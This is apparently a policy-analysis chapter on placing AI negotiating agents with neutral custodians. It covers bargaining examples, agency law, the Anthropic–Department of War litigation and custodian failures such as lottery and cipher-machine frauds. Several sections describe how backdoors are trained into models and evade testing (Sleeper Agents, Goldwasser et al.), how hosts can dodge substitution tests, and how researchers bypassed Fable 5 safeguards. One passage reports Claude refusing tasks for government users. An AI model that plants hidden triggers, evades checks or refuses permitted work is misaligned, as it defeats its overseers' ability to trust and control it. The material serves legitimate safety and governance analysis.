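A principal who deposits a delegate normally keeps a copy, so the files can be stolen from two places. If each site has a 5% chance of a theft in a given year, and the two risks are independent, the chance that the files are stolen rises from 5% to nearly 10%. A custodian's site may also be a more attractive target if it holds the delegates of many principals. A counterparty who stole the files would learn as much about the principal's limits as one who received them from escrow.

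Firms that host other people's models can suffer break-ins. OpenAI's agents were being tested on their hacking skills in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for many developers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the incident as one reason for its urgent work on monitoring and containment.

How much this matters depends on what the custodian holds. If anyone can download the weights, only the configuration is worth stealing. Encrypting a stored copy with a split key makes it much less useful to a thief, though the running copy remains exposed. If the custodian only approves changes and the principal keeps the files, custody creates no extra copy. The objection is strongest against neutral hosting of a closed model, where the custodian may also have to persuade the model's developer that its site is safe.

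### Cheaper assurances

Opponents of custody accept that a counterparty needs some assurance. They think a principal can keep the agent and provide that assurance through its reputation, a bond it forfeits if it cheats, contractual liability, or a public log of changes.

As with the penalties discussed earlier, to deter quiet retuning, the chance of detection multiplied by the principal's loss must exceed the 2.25 that retuning earns in each round of the two-firm example. The rival would notice retuning at once if demand were steady, because the margin would be 4.5 instead of 3, but it may never be sure retuning has occurred when demand fluctuates.

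| Assurance | Principal's loss if the rival finds out | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation with one rival, five more rounds | 10 | Above 22.5% |
| Reputation with ten such rivals, five more rounds | 100 | Above 2.25% |
| Forfeitable bond of 30 | 30 | Above 7.5% |
| Compensation for the rival's loss | 0.56 | No chance is high enough |
| Change log with no penalty attached | 0 | No chance is high enough |

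Reputation works because a rival who discovers the retuning goes back to producing 4, which lowers the principal's payoff by 2 in every later round. It works far better when other rivals also hear about the retuning. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving AI agents unique identifiers, so that an agent's record carries over from one deal to the next. But a reputation is little help in the last round of a relationship, or in a treaty that a government will negotiate only once. Other firms must also believe a rival's accusation, which the rival might have invented.

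A bond can be as large as the parties like, and an honest principal gets it back. The main cost is what the money could have earned elsewhere. At 5% a year and one round a year, a bond of 30 costs 1.5, which is most of the 2 that the commitment adds. If the rival could detect half of all retuning, a bond of 5 would be enough and cost 0.25. A bank can hold the money, but someone still has to decide whether the principal has cheated, and the principal controls most of the evidence.

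Ordinary liability is a surprisingly weak deterrent. A rival deceived by a secret switch to 4.5 earns 13.5 and would have earned about 14.06 had it known, so it loses only about 0.56. A court might find no loss at all, since an honest delegate would have left the rival with 9. The contract could set a fixed sum instead. But if only one case in ten is detected, that sum would have to be about 40 times the loss to deter the switch, and courts in some countries refuse to enforce sums that look like punishment.

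Liability works better when the principal has promised restraint. If the firms had agreed to produce 3 each, a secret switch to 4.5 would still gain the principal 2.25, but it would cost the rival 4.5. Compensation would then deter cheating if the chance of detection were above one half. (No court would enforce that cartel, but a promise not to use a customer's data against it has the same structure.)

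A principal who cheats can leave the change out of its log. An honest principal may also record too little. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes said too little. It has since promised to announce subtle changes too. A log is more useful alongside a bond or a contract that treats any unrecorded change as a breach, because the rival then needs to prove only that the change happened, not a motive.

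For a company with many repeat customers, reputation and a modest bond may well be cheaper than a custodian. These safeguards seem too weak for a single high-stakes deal, unless someone outside the principal's control can inspect the agent.

### Keeping the power to stop

Supporters of custody reply that a principal can give up the power to alter its delegate in secret and still keep the power to stop it. The AI Act's rules on human oversight already treat stopping as a separate power. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to override or reverse its output, so a custody contract for a high-risk delegate would have to let the principal reject an offer before it became binding.

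The two-firm example suggests that letting the principal visibly stop its delegate would preserve the useful commitment and prevent the extortion. As with open withdrawal from a treaty, a principal whose delegate is fixed at 6 would lose by stopping it, provided the rival has time to respond. But if the rival refuses the delegate that demands 15, the principal gets zero by leaving the delegate running and 16 by stopping it. The principal would stop it, and the rival, knowing this, would refuse to pay. Being able to stop the delegate would also limit the damage when demand falls.

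A stop button removes much of the reason for leaving the agent with its principal, but stopping the agent can also do harm. OpenAI kept ChatGPT running while it repaired GPT-4o, and a shutdown would have deprived every user of the model to fix one fault. Trade talks can usually wait a day, but an agent with open positions in a market may lose money every minute it is idle. A stopped agent also stays faulty until someone repairs it, so the parties still need a procedure for approving changes. And a stop button doesn't protect a principal that wants the agent to act after nobody is left to press it, as the Soviet leadership wanted Dead Hand to do.

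## What a fixed copy of the agent does and does not settle

A language model's answer depends on its weights, its configuration, the text it has just read and, under most sampling settings, a random draw. Custody fixes the weights and the configuration, so the counterparty can be sure that the delegate is as likely to give any particular response to a message today as it was on the day of the deposit. That rules out a later edit to the system prompt, but the principal has several other ways to change what the delegate does.

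### Information and instructions from the principal

Suppose the principal in the two-firm example deposits a delegate with the rule "produce half of the demand figure". The demand figure is 12, and the margin is this figure minus total output. The delegate produces 6 and the rival settles at 3. The principal then falsely tells its delegate that the demand figure has fallen to 9. The delegate produces 4.5 and the principal earns 20.25, the same as if it had retuned the agent, even though every file still matches its fingerprint.

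A custodian can prevent this if the delegate takes the figure from a published source. Prevention is harder when only the principal knows the facts, such as its own costs or how badly it needs the deal. The custodian can record what the principal told the delegate and when, but usually can't tell whether it was true. The contract would have to make the principal vouch for its reports, let an auditor compare them with its books, and set a payment the principal owes for false ones.

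A principal that keeps its own copy of the delegate can also use it to test instructions disguised as information. Suppose one in a thousand harmless-looking market reports would make the delegate abandon its commitment. A principal that tries 5,000 reports on its copy has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works, and it can then send only that one to the custodian. Accepting only rounded numbers in set fields would make this much harder, but a delegate that has to read draft contracts needs free text.

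The counterparty can look for such tricks too, but without a copy it has to try them in the actual talks. A locked delegate's weaknesses don't change, so a trick that works once will probably keep working until someone approves a repair.

### Tools, memory and other models

A delegate may look up prices, search documents or get a summary from another model. The deposit can fix which tools it calls, but not what those tools return. A principal that owns the price database can steer the delegate by editing it. An outside company may also, without intending any harm, replace the model behind a service and keep the service's name.

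The custodian can host some of these dependencies itself, such as a frozen copy of a reference library or a small model with downloadable weights. A live exchange rate can't be frozen, because the delegate needs the current one. For figures like that, the parties could choose three independent sources and use the middle value. If one source were corrupt, the result would still fall within the range set by the two honest ones.

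Memory is harder to check against a fingerprint because it is supposed to change. After a week of bargaining, the delegate's notes no longer match the fingerprint from the first day, even if no one has tampered with them. A custodian that runs the delegate could keep sole access to the notes and log every addition. It could also replay the logged messages from the deposited starting point to see whether the delegate writes the same notes again. The replay would require the original random draws and nearly identical hardware, since a small numerical difference can change one word and then everything after it.

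### Behavior trained in before the deposit

A principal can also train the change into the model in advance as a *backdoor*, which is behavior that appears only on certain inputs. A delegate might bargain firmly in every test, then give way or turn aggressive when a message contains a particular phrase, and a matching fingerprint would not reveal the backdoor.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that testing can't rule out a hidden backdoor. In one construction, whoever trains the model adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature. Someone with the secret signing key can slightly alter almost any input so that it carries a signature, which changes the model's output. Without the key, finding even one input on which the model differs from a clean one is as hard as forging a signature,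 so adding more test questions would not help.

That proof concerns testers who can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. An inspector with the files might notice the extra component, so Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction, for a simple method of training shallow networks. The trainer follows the method on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers it uses. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, an inspector who has the whole network and all the training data can't efficiently distinguish it from an honest one. This second proof is a reason for caution about what inspection can guarantee, but it doesn't extend to large language models trained in the usual way and doesn't show that inspection of a real delegate would fail.

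In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the aim. The fourth, which could only query the model and had neither its weights nor its training data, did not. This suggests that a custodian who can open the files has an advantage over a counterparty who sees only messages. But in both studies the researchers planted the behavior themselves, and a principal with money at stake would try harder to hide it. Detection methods can find some backdoors, but no method can certify that a large model is free of them.

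It is probably easier to deny the principal the chance to plant a backdoor. If the delegate uses weights that an unconnected developer published before anyone was considering the deal, the custodian can check them against the public release. The principal then contributes only a prompt and some code, which are short enough for people to read. If the delegate needs extra training, the custodian could do it on data that both sides have approved and choose the random numbers itself. The original developer could still have planted a backdoor for its own use or its government's. Two companies may accept that risk, but rival states might not.

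### Vetoes, second agents and the principal's own acts

A principal that can stop a delegate, or reject its offers before they become binding, can also use that power to choose among the delegate's answers. Suppose a delegate's sampling settings lead it to make a tough offer one time in five. If the principal can reject each mild offer and have the delegate try again, it has an 89% chance of getting a tough one within ten tries. The counterparty receives a genuine offer from an unaltered delegate, but one the principal has picked. The custodian could report every veto and restart to the counterparty, or reuse the same random draw so that trying again produces the same answer.

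The custodian has even less control over a second agent. Suppose the two firms agree to limit output and each deposits a delegate that produces 3. One principal's delegate keeps the agreement, but the principal has another agent sell 1.5 more under a different brand. This raises the principal's earnings from 18 to 20.25, just as secretly retuning its delegate would have done. A second agent would not help a principal whose delegate is fixed at 6, because selling more would lower its profit. So fixing one agent does more to support a promise to act than a promise to refrain, unless the principal also promises to act through no one else.

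The principal can also fail to do what the delegate agreed. For example, a delegate may order 6 units while the factory manager quietly makes 4.5. The delegate's signing key legally commits the principal to 6, but somebody still has to enforce that. The key also can't stop a government from sending an envoy to offer a third country the opposite of what its delegate promised.

### Withdrawing the delegate's authority

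The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (American Law Institute, 2006), a summary of legal rules that American courts often follow, states that a principal can normally withdraw an agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to. A principal that breaks such a promise may owe damages, but the authority ends once the agent has notice. Calling a delegate "irrevocable" in a contract therefore gives the counterparty a claim for money but doesn't stop the principal from revoking the delegate's authority.

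The law deals better with secret withdrawal of authority. An agent can keep *apparent authority* for as long as the principal's conduct gives the other side reason to believe the agent still speaks for the principal. A principal that secretly dismissed its agent would generally still be bound by a deal the agent then made with a counterparty that didn't know of the dismissal.

The main exception to revocability is a *power given as security*, defined in section 3.12. For example, a borrower who pledges shares may give the lender power to sell them if the loan goes unpaid. The borrower can't cancel that power, because it protects the lender. In general, such a power must protect a property right or secure a duty that exists apart from the agency itself, and the holder must hold it for their own benefit or a third person's. The person granting the power must do so when that right or duty arises,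 or in return for something of value. Under section 3.13, the power can't be revoked unless the parties have agreed otherwise. It ends when the debtor discharges the duty, when using the power becomes illegal or impossible, or when the person it protects gives it up.

A delegate that negotiates a price from scratch doesn't seem to fit this exception, because the principal doesn't yet owe the counterparty any duty to secure and the delegate works for the principal's benefit. A narrower power could fit. Suppose the principal promises to pay the counterparty 30 if the principal alters or withdraws the delegate before a fixed date, puts the money in escrow, and authorizes the custodian to pay it out. The custodian's power to pay out the money secures a separate duty to the counterparty. A person or company should hold this power, because the Restatement's commentary treats a computer program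 as its user's tool, not as an agent in the legal sense.

This would let the principal stop a malfunctioning delegate by paying a known amount. A payment of 30 would be harsh for an honest safety stop, so the parties might set a lower one for that case. Other countries have their own rules on revocation, and a state can repudiate its negotiator regardless of the private law of agency.

### What the custodian can do about each gap

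The custodian has the most control over what passes through its own machines. For everything else, the counterparty needs a promise from the principal, and sometimes from a model's developer.

| Gap | What a custodian can do | What needs a separate undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| False information | Take public figures from an agreed source and log the rest | The principal vouches for private figures and opens its books to an auditor |
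| Instructions disguised as data | Restrict the format and log every message | The principal agrees which kinds of information it may send |
| Outside tools and models | Host fixed copies, or combine independent sources | An outside developer promises not to replace its model without notice |
| Memory | Control access and log each addition | Little, if the custodian runs the delegate |
| Trained-in behavior | Check public weights, supervise extra training and inspect the files | The principal promises that there is no backdoor and pays if one comes to light |
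| Vetoes and restarts | Report them, or reuse the same random draw | The parties agree when the principal may reject an offer |
| Second agents and direct action | Very little, beyond guarding the signing key | The principal and its affiliates promise to negotiate only through the delegate |
| Withdrawal of authority | Tell the counterparty immediately | The principal accepts a notice period and a secured payment |

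A promise that there is no backdoor is weak because the counterparty may never discover that the principal broke it. A promise to use no other agent is easier to police in a small market, where rivals notice each other's sales, than between governments.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The nearest real test of how much reassurance a fixed copy provides is a dispute between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. Anthropic could no longer alter the models the department was using, but the department still came to regard Anthropic as a security risk.

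From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the arrangement in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the monitor couldn't intervene or affect the model's behavior. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

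In the fall of 2025 the department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. In early March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

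In California, the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that relied heavily on the idea that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models after deployment. The government later backed away from this idea and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The District Court found in its order of 27 August 2026 that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticized it in the press to protect the integrity of the company's models. The court found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. It also held that the designation violated the statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute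 covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary".

The second case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which applies to "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's reasons didn't matter. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

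MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority pointed to tasks Claude had refused to perform for government users and to a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore reasonably worry that a defense system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

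This can be reconciled with the California finding that Anthropic couldn't enforce its policy technologically if we distinguish the model already in use from the training that produced it. Anthropic could not intervene in a deployed copy to block a particular operation, but it could train the next model to refuse that kind of operation, and might already have trained the current one to do so.

The appeals court's view of future updates is less certain. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. The National Law Review article bases the holding on training and mentions updates only as a worry for other software suppliers, who might now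 count as risks because they can send them. Training was clearly central, but only the law firm's account makes updates part of the holding. If that account is right, a custodian that could refuse new versions would have addressed the court's concern about updates, but not its concern about training.

The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology can create a risk even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage. A custodian could stop the vendor from altering a model, but preventing it from withholding or conditioning access would also require a licence that the vendor couldn't cancel.

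Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like the terms before it in the statute, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith. MeriTalk reports that she thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, which is very different from an American company openly building safety restrictions into its products.

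Her point about openness matters for custody too. If a developer discloses a restriction before the deposit, the counterparty can accept or reject it, whereas a hidden restriction is a backdoor. Both count as manipulation under the majority's reading of the statute, but a custody contract should treat them very differently.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, by the same judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively applies to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's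 Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had appeared by early December 2026. The California ruling doesn't affect the second designation, so that designation stays in force unless a court or the department changes it.

The dispute is only a partial analogy. The partners who hosted Claude Gov were not neutral custodians, because none of them held an agreed deposit for both sides or was responsible for certifying that the running model matched it or for refusing an update. The department was also a principal worried about its supplier, whereas custody is mainly meant to reassure a counterparty about the principal.

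The courts ruled on what two procurement statutes and the Constitution allow officials to do, so neither had to decide whether a fixed model is trustworthy. The appeals court was reluctant to second-guess a military judgment. When it refused in April to suspend the designation, it cited the danger of judges managing the department's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A counterparty in ordinary talks would get no such deference, but it wouldn't need any, because it can refuse to deal with a delegate whose training it distrusts, however well the custodian has guarded the files.

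## How custodians fail or are captured

A counterparty who can't inspect the delegate depends on the custodian's report that the running copy matches the deposit. If the principal can buy a false report, custody is worse than no custody, because the counterparty then relies on a commitment that doesn't exist. Supporters of commercial custody reply that a custodian would lose too much by cheating, but that depends on who would cheat, who owns the custodian, and which governments can give it orders.

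### What a custodian must have at stake

In the two-firm example, the principal would pay a bribe of up to 2.25, its gain from secret retuning. A custodian that cares only about money will refuse if the chance of detection multiplied by what it would lose if caught exceeds the bribe. If the chance of detection is 10%, it must stand to lose more than 22.5 to refuse the largest bribe. A custodian can more easily have that much at stake than the principal can, because it also risks losing its other clients' business.

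Suppose a custodian has 60 clients and expects to earn 0.5 from each over the coming years, so it has 30 at stake. Taking a bribe costs it 3 on average, so it turns down a bribe of 2.25. But the client may also threaten to leave if the custodian refuses. Refusing then costs 0.5 for certain, which reduces the advantage of honesty, before counting the bribe, to 2.5. This is still slightly more than the bribe.

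If one client supplies half of the same business, refusing that client costs the custodian 15, while agreeing costs only 3 on average, so the custodian gives in without a bribe. With a 10% chance of detection, any client that brings in more than a tenth of the custodian's income can apply this pressure. A custodian that works mainly for one government or one large company is therefore vulnerable, even if it earns a great deal.

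Several principals might also bribe the same custodian. Each bribe adds income, but the custodian can lose its 30 only once. If each secret change has an independent 10% chance of coming to light, six bribes bring in 13.5 against an expected loss of about 14.1. Seven bring in 15.75 against about 15.7, so cheating becomes profitable. A reputation that protects one deal may not protect seven, so any bond should grow with the number of deposits.

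The analysis so far treats the custodian as a single decision-maker, but employees who cheat don't weigh the whole firm's losses, and an owner or a government may want something other than profit.

### Insiders who did the checking

Ronald Dale Harris worked for Nevada's Gaming Control Board, which regulates the state's casinos. Its agents inspected slot machines by connecting laptops to them, and Harris secretly wrote a program for those laptops. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*, the program installed a cheat whenever an agent inspected a machine. The machine would then pay a jackpot to anyone who bet coins in a particular sequence.

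By late 1994 Harris had also written a program that predicted the results of some electronic games without altering them. He and an accomplice, Reid McNeal, used it to win $10,000 in less than five minutes from a Las Vegas machine for keno, a game of guessing which numbers will come up. They then tried to win $100,000 in Atlantic City, but police arrested McNeal at the casino before it paid. *Excluded Individual*, the New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement's entry on McNeal, describes Harris as a specialist in detecting software and devices designed to cheat at slot machines.

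A Nevada judge sentenced Harris to seven years in prison. Prosecutors traced at least $42,000 in illegal jackpots but said nobody knew the real total. His lawyer claimed Harris had made only $15,000. Even if he made several times that, it was a small sum to risk his career and prison for.

Eddie Tipton had even more control over the machines he corrupted. He was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, a nonprofit that supplies games to state lotteries, and he wrote the software for the computers that drew their winning numbers. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) describes the fraud:

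1. Tipton replaced one file in the random number generator with a version that usually did nothing unusual.
2. The new file took over only on the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year, if that was a Wednesday or Saturday and the time was after 8 p.m.
3. It then calculated the winning numbers from facts that Tipton knew, such as the machine's name and how many numbers the game drew.
4. Tipton wrote several sets of possible numbers on index cards and gave them to a friend, Robert Rhodes, who bought the tickets.

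The supplier's own security chief had planted the file, which was a backdoor. Rhodes won a $2 million jackpot on 29 December 2007 and received $783,257.72 in cash after tax. Wisconsin held this draw twice a week, or about 314 times between that date and 29 December 2010, and only four of those draws met the backdoor's conditions. A tester who ran the machine on most days would have seen normal random numbers.

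Accounts differ on how the code got past the auditors, but in both, the file they approved was not the one that drew the numbers. *Code let lottery vendor predict winning numbers, police say* reports a forensic finding that someone installed the code after the audit. Rhodes, who was cooperating with prosecutors, said Tipton told him about compiling the software on camera while an outside auditor watched online, and slipping in a file with the same size and checksum as the genuine one.

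Checksums are mainly meant to catch accidental errors, and with some kinds it is easy to alter a file without changing its checksum. Nobody has publicly shown how to do this with SHA-256, a standard modern way to compute a file's fingerprint. But a strong fingerprint doesn't help if a dishonest insider runs the program that calculates it. An auditor should therefore use its own equipment and take the fingerprint from the machine running the AI agent.

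The fraud came to light when Iowa officials became suspicious of an attempt to claim a large jackpot from 2010, and their investigation led to Tipton. According to *Tipton brothers plead guilty to lottery scam* (Boshart, 2017), he pleaded guilty in Wisconsin and Iowa in June 2017 for his part in a scheme that fixed lotteries in five states and took $2.2 million. He told the judge he first wrote the code to see if he could.

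Investigators could prove how the Wisconsin fraud worked because the lottery had locked away its three old generators. An examiner recreated the conditions of the four suspect draws on them and got the same winning numbers. In the earlier Iowa case, the generators had been erased or destroyed and held no evidence. A delegate's custodian should therefore keep a sealed copy of the deposit and its logs for some years after the term ends, even though they could be stolen. The Iowa Supreme Court overturned an earlier conviction of Tipton because prosecutors had brought the charges too late. The time limit for a custody claim should run from the discovery of a secret change rather than from the change itself.

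### A custodian with a secret owner

The Swiss firm Crypto AG sold cipher machines to governments, and for nearly half a century its owners were the people those governments most needed protection from. According to the National Security Archive (2020), its founder, Boris Hagelin, met the American codebreaker William Friedman in Washington in 1951 and reportedly came to an informal understanding that gave the United States some control over the machines. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, agreed to buy the company for $5.75 million.

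The CIA and Germany's BND hid their ownership of Crypto AG behind front companies in Liechtenstein, chose its staff, designed its technology and directed its sales, according to Daily Sabah (2020). Scores of countries bought the company's encryption machines and used them to send secrets. The BND withdrew in the 1990s and sold its share to the CIA. Crypto AG's shareholders liquidated the company in 2018, and Liechtenstein's laws still shield their identities, according to a Daily Herald report.

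Switzerland, the host country, did not protect the customers either. A parliamentary inquiry found that the Swiss intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, and had later benefited from shared information. SecurityWeek reports that the service did not tell the Swiss government until late 2019. Russia and China never trusted the machines, so the deception worked best on countries with less reason to suspect a Swiss supplier or less ability to check one.

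Crypto AG is not an exact precedent, because it sold equipment and did not hold deposits. But its customers trusted it because it was an established specialist in a neutral country, and two parties might trust a custodian for much the same reasons. The honesty condition did not restrain Crypto AG, because its owners valued the secrets far more than the profits. A buyer who only wants money might also find a custodian worth buying. If the custodian in the example costs 30, the amount it expects to earn, the buyer would recover the price by collecting 2.25 from each of 14 retuned delegates.

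### Orders from a government

The law can force a custodian to act against a depositor, even if the custodian's staff are honest and its owners are known. Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, held about €190 billion for Russia's central bank when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The EU banned transactions with the bank's reserves, and Euroclear had to comply. In 2024 the EU also began taking most of the profits Euroclear earned on the frozen cash, to help Ukraine.

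In December 2025 the EU made its freeze on Russian central bank assets indefinite, so it no longer needed a unanimous vote every six months. EU leaders then set aside a plan to use the frozen assets to fund a loan to Ukraine, and agreed to borrow €90 billion instead. Belgium had resisted the plan, partly because it feared the legal consequences. Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow for about 18.2 trillion roubles.

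The EU used legislation to freeze the Russian central bank reserves held at Euroclear, and the immunity from foreign courts that such reserves usually have did not prevent this. Euroclear complied without being bribed, even though its many other clients gave it a strong reason to protect its reputation. Supporters see the freeze as a justified response to a war of aggression, but a state choosing a custodian for its delegate will notice that Euroclear could not stay neutral once its host jurisdiction had taken a side.

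The US government used a different power in June 2026 to stop an AI model that its developer was hosting. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring any foreign national from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the United States, even to its own foreign employees, and gave no specific details of the security concern.

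Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this happened late the same day. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Users got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

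A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said several weaker models could do the same. Some policy experts thought the government was punishing the company after their earlier dispute over military use, while a cybersecurity researcher argued that Anthropic had invited the order by describing its own product as dangerous. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that the order raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to a model. Whether or not they can, a delegate built on Fable 5 would have stopped within hours, probably in the middle of a negotiation.

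Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic, working with the government, had trained to screen users' requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. When a request is blocked, the system notifies the user and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

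For a delegate in custody, the new classifier would change the configuration, even if the weights stayed the same. A different model might now answer a message that mentioned software security. The principal would receive notice of the block, but the counterparty might not. A custody contract should treat a restart after a government order as a new version and let the counterparty reject it.

The suspension shows that a custodian relying on someone else's model must account for the developer's government as well as its own. It is not a case of a neutral custodian failing, because Anthropic developed the model and held no deposit for two opposing sides. The suspension was also public from the first evening, which makes it less harmful to a counterparty than quiet retuning.

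### Lost keys and insolvency

Prime Trust, a Nevada company that held dollars and cryptocurrency for other firms, failed partly because it lost access to some of its old digital wallets. It had gone back to using them before it discovered the problem in December 2021. Nevada's Financial Institutions Division alleged that, over the next few months, Prime spent about $76 million of its customers' money on replacement cryptocurrency to meet withdrawals, so customers who got their coins back had no reason to notice the problem.

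In June 2023 the regulator told a state court that Prime owed its customers about $85 million in ordinary currency but held about $3 million. The company filed for bankruptcy that August, and its customers had to make claims like other creditors.

A custodian that loses a delegate's files can usually get another copy from the principal. But if it loses the signing key, nobody can make a binding offer through that delegate again. The custodian might be tempted to hide the loss, as Prime did, perhaps by loading a similar model and reporting that nothing was wrong. Regular recovery drills, in which the holders rebuild the delegate from the stored deposit while an outsider watches, would reveal a lost key before anyone needed it.

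### Hosts that run a different model

Companies that host AI models can save money by running a cheaper version. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a way to detect this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). A tester who has the published weights runs them to collect reference answers to a set of prompts, then sends the same prompts to the host. Because answers vary at random, the tester checks whether the two sets of answers differ more than two sets from the same source would by chance.

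A simple version of the test, which compares answers position by position, detected a range of alterations with a median success rate of 77.4%, using an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released.

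These results are now historical and don't prove fraud. A host may compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, use different software, or make a mistake. But a counterparty needs to know it is dealing with the agreed delegate, and an innocent substitution can change the delegate's offers as much as a dishonest one.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) detects changes to a hosted model by repeatedly requesting a single token (a word or part of a word) and tracking the probabilities that the model assigns to it. The method detected changes as small as one step of extra training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works only if the host reveals the probabilities, which a custody contract could require. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers of well-known models and found that the models failed nearly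 46% of its identity checks. These resellers are much less reputable than the large cloud companies, so the figure is weak evidence of what a careful custodian would do.

A host that expects tests can also try to evade them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that methods that rely only on a model's text have trouble detecting subtle or adaptive substitutions. If a host sends only one request in ten to a cheaper model, the average difference shrinks to a tenth, and a tester needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect it. The test questions must also look like real negotiating messages, or the host can send them to the genuine delegate and everything else to the substitute. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware as a stronger check.

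### Selling the principal's secrets

The counterparty may also bribe the custodian. In the two-firm example it has no secret to buy, since the principal wants its rival to know that the delegate will produce 6. But suppose a delegate is negotiating the sale of something the buyer values at 100, with secret instructions to accept no less than 60. If the two would otherwise settle at 80, the buyer would pay up to 20 to learn the minimum.

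Such a leak is much harder to detect than retuning. Every file still matches its fingerprint, the delegate behaves normally, and a buyer who holds out for 61 may just have guessed well. If the chance of detection is 2%, the custodian must stand to lose more than 1,000 if caught to have a financial reason to refuse a bribe of 20. An employee with access only needs to read one line and remember it. Harris's keno program similarly let him exploit what he knew about the machine without touching it.

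The best protection is to keep anyone from reading the line. The principal can encrypt its minimum so that only the approved software in a sealed enclave can open it, much as the AVERI trial protected its questions. If staff must have access for repairs, the custodian can log every time someone opens the prompt and tell the principal. The principal should also have its own right to an audit, because a counterparty who benefits from the leak won't ask for one.

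### Choosing safeguards

No single safeguard deals with all of these failures, and some make another failure more likely.

| Failure | Safeguard | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| The principal bribes the custodian | A bond that grows with the number of deposits, and a limit on any one client's share of income | Cheating that almost nobody could detect, and owners who don't care about money |
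| An insider alters the delegate | Dual control, with regular rotation of staff | A colleague who approves a change without understanding it, or a backdoor that an earlier employee left |
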